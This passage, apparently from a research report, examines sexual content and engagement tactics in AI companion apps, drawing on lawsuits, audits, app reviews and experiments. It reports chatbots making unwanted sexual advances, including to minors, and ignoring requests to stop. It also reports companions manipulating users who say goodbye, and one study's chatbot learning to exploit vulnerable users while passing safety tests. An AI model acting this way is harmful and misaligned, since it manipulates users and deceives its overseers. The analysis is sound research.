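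Meta's conduct fits poorly with the prediction that large companies restrict sexual content first because they have more to lose. OpenAI, which dropped a planned adult mode, fits it better. Meta had an enormous advertising business to protect and still allowed romantic chat with children until a journalist asked about it. Perhaps its managers thought nobody outside the company would see the rules. If so, the risk of getting caught is what restrains companies, and that risk is much lower for private conversations than for a stream that thousands of people can watch and report.

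### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI's users write most of its characters, which puts it somewhere between a streaming platform and xAI. The company banned explicit content, but families said its chatbots still engaged in sexual role-play with children.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide that February. She alleged that chatbots had drawn him into romantic and sexual conversations and that the app's design had made him dependent on it. Two Texas families sued that December. One said their daughter had started using the app at nine and had encountered sexualised conversations on it.

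Garcia also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked before starting the company. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had said in an interview that large companies faced too much brand risk to launch anything fun. Garcia's lawyers used such remarks to argue that the founders knew the technology was dangerous. Shazeer wasn't talking about sexual role-play, and "fun" could mean almost anything, but his remark supports the prediction that large companies are more cautious.

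Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. Sexual role-play is hard to place on either side of that line. A seductive reply looks more like expression than a missing age check does, but if a company trained its chatbot on the replies that kept people talking, the reply is partly a result of the design.

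In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on terms they didn't disclose, so no jury decided the claims. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial.

The chat logs in these cases are good evidence that sexual conversations with minors took place, but weaker evidence about motive. Unlike in the xAI case, no published instruction told the chatbots to be sexual, and a model trained on large amounts of romantic fiction might respond that way without one. The logs also aren't enough to separate the effect of sexual role-play from that of everything else in a child's life, including many hours of non-sexual chat. Character.AI's failure to prevent these conversations may be reason enough to hold it responsible, whether or not it hoped to profit from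 them.

### Influencers who sold chatbots of themselves

A few performers have worked in both markets. In May 2023 Caryn Marjorie, a Snapchat influencer with about 1.8 million followers, released CarynAI, a voice chatbot that the company Forever Voices had modelled on her. Users paid $1 a minute for it to act as their girlfriend. Fortune reported that it brought in $71,610 in a week of testing, mostly from men. Later that month, Forever Voices released a similar chatbot of Amouranth, a Twitch streamer known for her hot-tub streams, at the same price.

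At $1 a minute, $71,610 pays for almost 1,200 hours of conversation, about seven times the number of hours in a week. Marjorie could not have given her fans that much private attention herself, but the chatbot could hold private conversations with many customers at once. Because it charged by the minute, it is the clearest case of a companion product that earns more the longer the user stays.

Within weeks, reporters found that CarynAI would take part in sexually explicit conversations. Marjorie said that nobody had programmed it to do so, that it seemed to have "gone rogue", and that her team was working to stop it. Her account is plausible because customers who pay for a virtual girlfriend will often steer the conversation towards sex, and a chatbot built to please them will tend to follow. But a seller who wanted to keep both the income and a clean reputation would say the same thing.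 Nobody has published figures on whether the explicit conversations lasted longer than the others, so we don't know whether they made the product more profitable. The first week's takings offer little evidence either, because they came from fans trying something new.

Forever Voices shut down after police arrested its founder in October 2023. Another company took over CarynAI, and Marjorie ended the project in early 2024. She later said that the chatbot's replies had disturbed her more than what users wrote to it. A streamer can ignore an unwelcome request, end the stream or ban the viewer, even if she loses a gift. Marjorie took no part in CarynAI's chats, so she couldn't refuse requests that users made to a chatbot with her name and voice.

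## What audits and user reviews of AI companion apps find

Internal documents can show what a company told its staff or its chatbot to do. To find out what users encounter, researchers install the app and record what happens, much as Ye did with Douyin and Momo. These audits are good evidence of what an app offers a new user. They can't show why the company built the app that way, how months of use affect people, or whether a feature raises revenue. User reviews and interviews cover longer use, but they come from people who chose to share their experiences.

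### Five popular apps

Rauh and colleagues audited Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise a character. A researcher followed a script in three rounds, first opening an account and creating a character, then trying everything a user can do without paying, and finally testing the paid features. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent.

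The whole team annotated the recordings of each app's first round, and two people independently annotated those of the second and third. Nearly half of the 575 annotations were for dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer users towards choices that benefit the company at the users' expense. Almost a third were for anthropomorphism, such as a character that claims to have feelings or a past. Only 32 were for objectification and erotica.

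| App | Dark patterns | Anthropomorphism | Objectification and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 63 | 51 | 0 |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | 24 |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | 2 |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | 4 |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | 2 |

All five apps used dark patterns to a similar extent, but Linky accounted for three-quarters of the erotica. Replika had the most dark patterns and no erotica, so an app can evidently push users hard to keep using it and spend money without sexual content.

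The counts are a rough guide because they measure how many things the annotators noticed, not how often a user would see them. HiWaifu has only two annotations for erotica, but its first screen, which every new user sees, showed sexualised content. Linky's did too. Neither app had checked whether the user wanted it.

Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Users have to find at least four settings on two screens to turn notifications off, but Linky gives them in-app currency for turning notifications on. Some messages were sexually explicit, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether a chatbot or another human user had written them. If people wrote them, Linky had failed to moderate its users, as a streaming platform might. But Linky shares responsibility for the messages whoever wrote them, because it promoted them through its notifications and chat list.

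Results from one test account could be unusual, so Rauh and colleagues also searched 13,984 Google Play reviews from April 2025 to April 2026. For each app, they used software to find the reviews most similar to a description of each behaviour, then counted the relevant ones by hand. They found 12 relevant reviews about stereotypes or erotica for Linky, nine of them critical, and between one and five for each of the other apps. Because they checked only the closest matches, the counts can't show how common a complaint is, but they confirm that Linky stands out from the other apps.

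Rauh and colleagues suggest that erotic content can be seen as a way to increase engagement. This is plausible for Linky, but its first screen could also show sexual characters simply because the app ranks characters by use and existing users prefer sexual ones. The researchers didn't know how the app ranks its characters.

### A wider sample

In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) found 489 apps in the Apple and Google stores that advertised AI companionship. In December 2025 they tried 30 of them: the ten with the most reviews, ten chosen at random from the rest of the top 10%, and ten from the remaining 90%. They sent each companion the same nine messages, which began with "Hi" and included a request to say something sexy, and they made no purchases.

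Only one app, CHAI, sent a sexually explicit message. On Android, it did so after a request for something sexy. On an iPhone, it tried to send one in reply to "Hi", and the attempt triggered an age check. Two other apps showed nude companions without any request or payment.

Linky was also one of the 30, and it sent nothing explicit in reply to the nine messages. The earlier audit most likely got a different result because Rauh and colleagues explored the whole app and waited for notifications, although Linky may also have changed in the month between the two tests. Finding nothing explicit in a short chat doesn't prove that an app is free of unrequested sexual content. The sample of less popular apps is also small. If one in five such apps sent explicit messages, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about one time in nine.

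More apps sold sexual content than pushed it on users. Of the 30 apps, 19 charged for enhanced chat, such as unlimited messages, and five of these explicitly offered "spicy" or "NSFW" (not safe for work) chat. Five of the 25 apps that could generate images or video sold or allowed explicit material. Seven apps let users dress the companion, mostly for a fee, and six of those offered revealing clothes such as underwear or bikinis.

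On these figures, only a minority of apps openly sell explicit chat. Suggestive presentation is probably much more common, but Brigham and colleagues chose not to count sexual imagery because people and cultures disagree about what is sexual. They did note that many of the apps showed companions with minimal clothing and exaggerated bodies. Both audits also left out web-only services, where explicit content may well be more common because they don't have to pass an app store's review.

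### Levels, daily rewards and random draws

Several features of companion apps have a counterpart in live streaming, but they often work differently without a human performer or an audience.

Relationship levels, which Paradot tracks with points, are one example. Brigham and colleagues found levels of some kind in 12 of their 30 apps, including seven of the ten most reviewed. Unlike TikTok's gifter levels, a companion app's levels can rise through regular conversation, so they reward time as well as money. For sexual content, what a level unlocks matters more than how users reach it. A streamer who receives a large gift decides what to offer in return, like the woman who invited big givers to a private chat group and later closed it. When an app unlocks more "intimacy" at a higher level, the company has set the reward for continued use in advance, and the character can't withdraw it.

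Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts this reward on the subscription screen, so users see the offer to subscribe every time they collect it. The nearest equivalent in streaming is the alert that a followed streamer has gone live, which gives viewers a reason to come right away because the stream will end. AI companions are always available, so developers have to create a reason for users to return each day.

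Some apps reward users more directly for their time. Anna AI Sweetheart gives one "gem" for every five minutes in the app, and two other apps in the sample had similar rewards. Six apps gave currency for watching adverts. A company that rewards people for staying presumably expects to earn more from their time, through advertising or later purchases, than the rewards cost. The rewards don't show whether that expectation is correct.

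Linky also has games in which users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity, and others that work like slot machines. Random draws make the price of a particular item hard to see. If a draw costs 50 cents and has a 1% chance of producing the card a user wants, the card costs $50 on average, but more than a third of users will still not have it after spending that much.

Live-stream viewers also take chances with their money. They send gifts during a contest without knowing which host will win, and a host may thank them for a 50-yuan gift or not notice it. But their gifts help the host they support, and other viewers' gifts affect the result. In a random draw, by contrast, the company sets the odds and keeps the money. Rauh and colleagues don't report that Linky's cards were sexual, so the draws are evidence of pressure to spend rather than of sexualised selling.

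Apps where users publish characters for others are the most similar to streaming. Sixteen of the 30 apps in the wider sample allowed this. Nine had leaderboards of characters or their creators, seven let users follow one another, and three had creator programmes with perks such as a verified badge. If suggestive characters attract more use, these leaderboards could create the same ranking loop that gifts create in streaming.

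The five-app audit slightly supports this. The three apps with marketplaces for user-made characters account for 30 of the 32 annotations for erotica, and Replika and Nomi, which have no such marketplace, account for the other two. The pattern depends largely on Linky, which has many of the 30, but it is what the ranking loop would produce.

### Grok's companions in longer tests

Testers can miss on a first visit what happens once a user has spent hours with a character. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, covers longer use of Grok. The organisation tested the chatbot from November 2025 to January 2026 with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. It used free and paid accounts and entered adult ages on some, as teenagers can easily do.

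Several companions were built for erotic role-play. Ani steered chats towards sexual content, which fits the instructions the Washington Post found in the source code. Companions sent notifications inviting users to continue a conversation, including a sexual scene. Users could unlock clothing for a companion by keeping up a "streak", and raise the relationship level by spending time talking or doing things the companion "likes". Full access to the companions required a paid plan.

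Grok's clothing reward resembles the experience of one female streamer, who received more gifts when she dressed differently. She learned this by trying it and could stop whenever she liked, whereas xAI built the link between use and clothing into Grok, so every user of the feature has the same incentive to return.

Grok's website didn't check ages, and the app accepted whatever age the user entered. Accounts registered to under-18s could access only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. But in prolonged conversations, Good Rudi began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and with explicit sexual content. This looks more like a failed safeguard than a sales tactic, but a teenager would encounter the same material either way. A tester who sent only a few messages would probably have judged the character safe.

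Common Sense Media doesn't report how many conversations it held or in how many Good Rudi failed, so its assessment can't show how often such failures happen. The assessment concludes that xAI designed the companion features to create dependency. The testers saw features that could have this effect, but they didn't measure whether anyone became dependent or learn why xAI added them.

Software can run far more conversations than human testers can. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used simulated users with different personas to talk to Replika in high-risk situations, then labelled 1,674 dialogues for harmful content and emotion. This covers many more kinds of user than one scripted account, but a simulated user can't grow attached to a companion or regret a purchase. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) therefore recommends following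 real users over time through surveys, interviews, chat data they agree to share, and controlled experiments.

### What Replika users complained about

App store reviews provide evidence about longer use without anyone having to plan a study in advance. In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied reviews of Replika from the US Google Play store, which they narrowed down in several steps.

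| Step | Reviews left |
|---|---|
| All English reviews, September 2017 to October 2023 | 154,315 |
| After removing very short and long reviews | 102,585 |
| After software had kept only the negative ones | 35,105 |
| After GPT-3.5 had picked out complaints of sexual harassment | 1,040 |
| After the researchers had removed false matches | 800 |

The researchers write that users "frequently" experienced unsolicited advances, but their figures can't establish this. The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.8% of all reviews of suitable length. Such complaints never exceeded 2.97% of reviews in any month. The true share of users who received unwanted advances could be much higher than 0.8%, because most people who are bothered by a chatbot never write a review. The researchers also left out long reviews, which may contain the most detailed complaints. They checked every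 review that GPT-3.5 flagged, but looked for complaints it had missed only in a trial set of 500.

The complaints are more useful for showing what went wrong. Some fit more than one category.

| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent sexual behaviour, often after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for the user's own | 106 | 13.2% |
| Romantic or sexual messages followed by a prompt to pay | 93 | 11.6% |
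| Settings, downvotes or commands to stop that didn't work | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. Some users chose a setting such as "friend" or "brother" to avoid advances but still received them.

The 93 complaints about prompts to pay, about one in five of the reviews detailed enough to classify, bear most directly on the profit motive. Users typically described a blurred sexual picture from the chatbot, followed by an offer of the premium plan. One received such a prompt at the seventh message of a first conversation. If the profit argument is right, sexual content should appear just before a request for payment, as these users typically described.

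A language model can start flirting without anyone planning it, but a company has to build a blurred picture that leads to a payment screen. Replika's developer, Luka, may have built this feature for users who wanted such pictures and failed to keep it away from everyone else, but it still connected sexual content to a sale. The reviews don't show how many people paid or how many potential subscribers left in disgust.

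The timing of the complaints also suggests that product decisions contributed to them. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and peaked that December, when erotic selfies became available for male avatars too. (The researchers' text once gives the peak as December 2023, but their data ends before then.) Complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. Changes in the number or kind of users could also have affected the figures, but news coverage can't have caused the peak, which came just before the press began covering the story.

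Namvarpour and colleagues also found Facebook adverts from the summer of 2024 that promoted Replika with flirting, role-play and provocative selfies, so Luka was still advertising romance well over a year after the restriction. The November 2025 audit found no erotica in Replika. This shows that a new subscriber could use the app without encountering any, but it doesn't prove that long conversations never turn sexual.

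### Sixteen people with AI partners

Interviews can explain what a two-sentence complaint leaves out. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who had, or had previously had, a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. The participants used products ranging from Replika and Character.AI to general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

One woman said her companion on the app Maoxiang turned every topic into something sexual. When she objected, it argued that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature. Another woman told her Character.AI companion to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised and then started again. A male participant had chosen Kindroid because it let him create explicit images, which Replika and Nomi did not. That feature would presumably have put the two women off.

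The clearest link between a companion's behaviour and payment comes from a woman who used an app called BIMOBIMO. She said that her AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and she had to work to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay for more. Gift contests on live streams also turn conflict into spending, but their viewers know they are watching a show. Her account doesn't establish that the company trained the companion to pick fights, because any intense conversation would use up the free messages faster.

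The study introduces the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interfaces that exploit people's wish to build and look after relationships. It describes companions that ask for reassurance, end almost every message with a question and resist a break-up. Other researchers have tested the last of these in an experiment on manipulative farewells. The term is useful, but the study tends to treat everything a companion does as something its maker designed.

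Some of the examples suggest causes other than a plan to increase revenue. One participant's ChatGPT partner expressed worry that he would stop talking to it once his life improved, although OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT mainly as a romantic partner. His role-play or the model's general training could have produced that reply. Another participant's companion became possessive and threatened suicide when she wanted to leave. A user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the possessiveness may have come partly from the source material. Character.AI was still responsible for what its service sent her, but the case is weak evidence of a plan to increase revenue.

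The sample is also too small and self-selected to show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and the participants chose which parts of their chats to share.

### Why the apps differ so much

The five companion apps that Rauh and colleagues tested all sell both subscriptions and in-app currency, yet their annotations for erotica range from 0 to 24. Pricing alone can't explain that range, which is evidence against the idea that earning from attention pulls every companion app towards sexual content. None of the five charges only a flat subscription, so they can't be used to test the prediction that selling tokens leads to more unrequested sexual content than a flat subscription does.

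Differences between audiences may explain more. Some people want erotic role-play, while others want a friend and may leave when the conversation turns sexual. One Replika reviewer decided to uninstall the app for this reason. Suppose each person in the first group would spend $10 on an app that opens with erotica and nothing on one without it, while each person in the second would spend $5 unless erotica put them off. The table below shows what an app would earn from 1,000 new users.

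| Share who want erotica | App that opens with erotica | App without erotica |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| 35% | $3,500 | $3,250 |

A small difference in who downloads the app is enough to change which choice is more profitable, so two companies that want revenue equally could build very different products. The variation between apps is evidence against a uniform incentive towards sexual content, but some companies could still have a strong one.

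A companion app can avoid this choice by asking newcomers what they want and showing erotica only to adults who choose it. With 30% in the first group, it would earn $6,500, far more than either app in the table earns. Linky and HiWaifu still showed sexualised content before finding out whether the user wanted it. Perhaps they expected few newcomers to mind, or hoped to win over people who would have said no.

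## What experiments and surveys show about companion users

To measure how a chatbot affects its users, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions of it. Companies have run such experiments to learn which replies keep people talking, and academics have run them to learn how these conversations affect people.

### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of training a companion chatbot for engagement. It comes from Chai Research, whose app CHAI was the only one of 30 to send Brigham and colleagues a sexually explicit message. The researchers started with a small language model trained on novels, because ordinary conversational data made its replies bland. They trained a second, smaller model on millions of snippets of real chats to predict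 whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. In the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw the one that the second model scored highest.

Chai also tried training the scoring model to predict whether a user would press the button for a different reply. It compared the versions over 30 days, using separate groups of new users. The table shows changes relative to the same chatbot without scoring.

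| What the scoring model predicted | Average conversation length | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10% of users came back on day 30 without scoring, a 30.3% increase would raise that to 13%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the ranking of the three versions is uncertain. Still, the version that lengthened conversations most seems to have kept the fewest users. A company that charges a flat subscription would prefer the second version, which retained more people and added hardly any chat for the company to pay for.

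Irvine and colleagues don't report what the winning replies contained. The replies could have been funnier, more coherent or more flirtatious. Chai released the conversations and models, so other researchers could check whether flirtatious replies score higher. The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with "X%" where some results should be, which is a reason not to rely on its exact figures.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines how training a chatbot on user feedback could go wrong. The researchers trained a small Llama model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. These users wanted therapy-style conversation, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice, or answers to political questions. Some of the therapy users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit,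 and within a few rounds of training it did so. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem. Extra safety training had little effect on the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

A companion trained this way might flirt only with users who respond to flirting, so an auditor who sends nine neutral messages would see nothing wrong. But the simulation made vulnerable users easy to identify, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Real users may leave fainter clues. Also, none of the four settings was sexual.

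Since those two studies, Meta has described similar training on real users at a much larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's researchers trained its assistant to earn heart reactions, which users left on about one message in 1,000. In a live test, the version with the strongest training got 28% more hearts, or roughly 13 per 10,000 messages instead of 10. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a correct one.

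When pushed too far, the training also produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. Chai's first scoring model would have discouraged these sign-offs, since few people keep writing after a friendly goodbye and the model would count it as a failure. What a chatbot learns from its users therefore depends heavily on which of their actions the company rewards.

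*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta tested eight of them against their predecessors for a week each. Seven increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users used them. Active users used the remaining version 2.9% less, because its training had produced replies that scored unusually well with the model that predicted users' preferences but didn't please users.

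Meta also built models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. It decided not to train the chatbot directly on these models because they were too easy to game. One reason was that the mix of positive and negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model could score a reply by its topic rather than its quality. Engagement training could favour romance in this way, but Nie and colleagues don't say which topics scored higher. The measures they list for monitoring replies include emoji, length and preachiness, but not flirtation.

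None of these experiments measured sexual content, so the prediction that engagement training makes chatbots more suggestive with receptive users is still untested. The experiments do show that companies can train chatbots on users' behaviour, that this can increase use, and that it changes the chatbot's manner in ways nobody asked for.

### When the user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to keep them talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a language model played the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Manipulative replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on CHAI and none on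 Flourish, a wellbeing app.

The paper's headline figure, that 37% of replies to goodbyes were manipulative, excludes Flourish, one of the six apps. Across all 1,200 goodbyes, the share is 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies were some version of "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might also say. Without those replies, the rate for the other five apps falls to about 25%.

CHAI published a method for training companions to hold longer chats, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes of the five. This is some evidence against the idea that such training makes companions clingy, though CHAI may have changed its training since 2023.

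De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
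|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint (the companion grabs the user's arm) | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

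All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's abstract reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but that figure exaggerates the effect because people who got a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing afterwards. The strongest reply added 82 seconds to the time people stayed.

Enjoyment didn't explain the extra use, but curiosity did for the "one more thing" reply. Across all five replies, anger led people to write more, with answers such as "Are you threatening me?", but not to stay longer. In about 75% of 250 conversations where the user wrote back, the user said again that they were leaving. 43% included a polite answer and 15% a hostile one. The extra use resembles "moreish" use in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, where people carry on without getting more out of it.

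Goodbye replies that used restraint or neglect made people much more likely to say they would quit, while replies that used curiosity had no measurable downside. A company that tuned its goodbyes for profit would therefore use curiosity most. In the apps, however, curiosity made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while restraint and neglect together made up about a third. Many of these replies probably came from models imitating clingy characters in fiction rather than from a retention team.

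The direct gain in time spent also looks small. In De Freitas and colleagues' three sets of chat records, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a goodbye. If 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, and the types of reply occur in the same proportions as in the apps, the average gain is about two to four seconds per conversation. Heavy users would lose more time, because people say goodbye more often in long chats.

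The effect didn't depend on how well people knew the companion. In another experiment with 1,160 adults, the curiosity reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. But no one heard the same hook many times, and an intention to quit a fictional app is weaker evidence than a cancelled subscription. The replies in these experiments weren't sexual either, though the paper gives one example of a hook in which the companion offers to show the user a selfie, so an app could easily combine hooks with sexual content.

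### A month with a warmer chatbot

Companion apps differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of a warm manner on users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied only the chatbot's manner. They identified a direction in the internal activity of a Llama model that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour: joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had experiences and showing an interest in the user. They adjusted the chatbot's warmth by adding or subtracting multiples of this direction. A multiplier of +1 gave the warmest version, 0 the ordinary model and −1 a cold, formal one.

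Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Difference, warm versus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
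| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 (not statistically significant) |

People initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Their sense of being understood also declined. They became sadder at the end of conversations, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, as also happens in addiction.

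About 23% of participants showed that pattern. Talking to a warm version instead of a cold one led about 43 more people per 1,000 to show it. The figure was about 91 for a warm version combined with emotional topics, which is closer to how people use companions. These classifications describe trends in people's ratings over a month and are not diagnoses. Some people who grow sad about losing a pleasant routine will forget it within days.

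Attachment peaked at a warmth multiplier of about +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was as warm as a multiplier of 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. A company that trained for attachment would probably settle on moderate warmth, which users may find harder to recognise as a tactic than gushing affection.

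People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Compared with people in a separate study who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the emotional group hadn't changed. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to improve emotional health rather than harmed it, but Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

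The null result for wellbeing is fairly precise for the average user but much less informative about a vulnerable minority. If 2% of people got worse by a full standard deviation, a serious decline, the average would drop by only 0.02, well within the margin of error of 0.05. The daily conversations were also much shorter than the 75 minutes that Character.AI reported for its users, and the warmth in the experiment was friendly rather than sexual.

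### Does it relieve loneliness?

Some studies find that companions help. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. The records from that work cover 314 people who talked with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) is a randomised trial of Flourish, the app that never tried to stop users from leaving. After six weeks, people with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. They used it on three or four days a week on average, more than the two the trial required. The result is about mood rather than loneliness, but it suggests that an app can do people some good without pressing them to stay.

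OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the largest trial of how ChatGPT affects its users socially and emotionally, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or free topics. Over the month, participants became very slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

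People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for the text group. Because people were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that an expressive voice keeps them talking longer. At the same amount of daily use, the voice group was also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group, with a coefficient of −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the voice changed how long people talked, so people with equal daily use in different groups may differ in other ways. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness (0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) and slightly less dependence (−0.06) than free conversation.

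Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier (coefficient 0.03), more dependent on it (0.10) and less sociable (−0.05). Participants weren't assigned to heavy use, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more because of the breakup. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start but couldn't adjust for later events.

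A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million real conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those cues. In 4,076 survey responses, the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though most of them didn't. OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers, so the company was studying its own product, but the results aren't especially flattering.

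Another way to test the effect is to take the chatbot away. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person, but their general mood didn't measurably change. Two weeks after the block ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

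Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and everyday tasks, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their conversation topics. Some said that during the block they had asked friends, family or colleagues about things they would normally have asked the AI. A chatbot may therefore make people a little lonelier without flirting or clinging, by answering questions that a person would otherwise have answered. The participants knew they were giving up AI and may have made an extra effort to see people, which would exaggerate the effect. Zhao and colleagues also found no larger benefit for people who used AI for more hours a day, which is another reason to doubt that the correlation in Fang's trial reflects the effect of heavy use.

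These results are compatible. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but their wellbeing was no better at the end of the month. A companion may help a lonely person who has nobody to call, but may lead someone with friends nearby to see those friends less. The average effects are all small, and a product that helped some users and harmed others could easily show no average effect.

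### How many people use AI for companionship or sex

Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how they used AI. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Of that third, 68% used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used products designed for companionship, which means less than 2% of British adults used the dedicated apps. The sample matched the national census and covered all ages, which may explain much of the gap between these figures and the 72% in the survey of American teenagers.

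Those figures don't separate sex or romance from asking for comfort after a bad day. Much of the evidence on sexual use comes from online posts, which people write because something delighted or upset them. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, put 665 posts, or 20% of its total, in a group about risky or undesired behaviour by chatbots. Many of the people in that group who wrote about sex described uninvited advances or a sudden jump to explicit content. Few of them thought the chatbot had got the level of sexual behaviour right.

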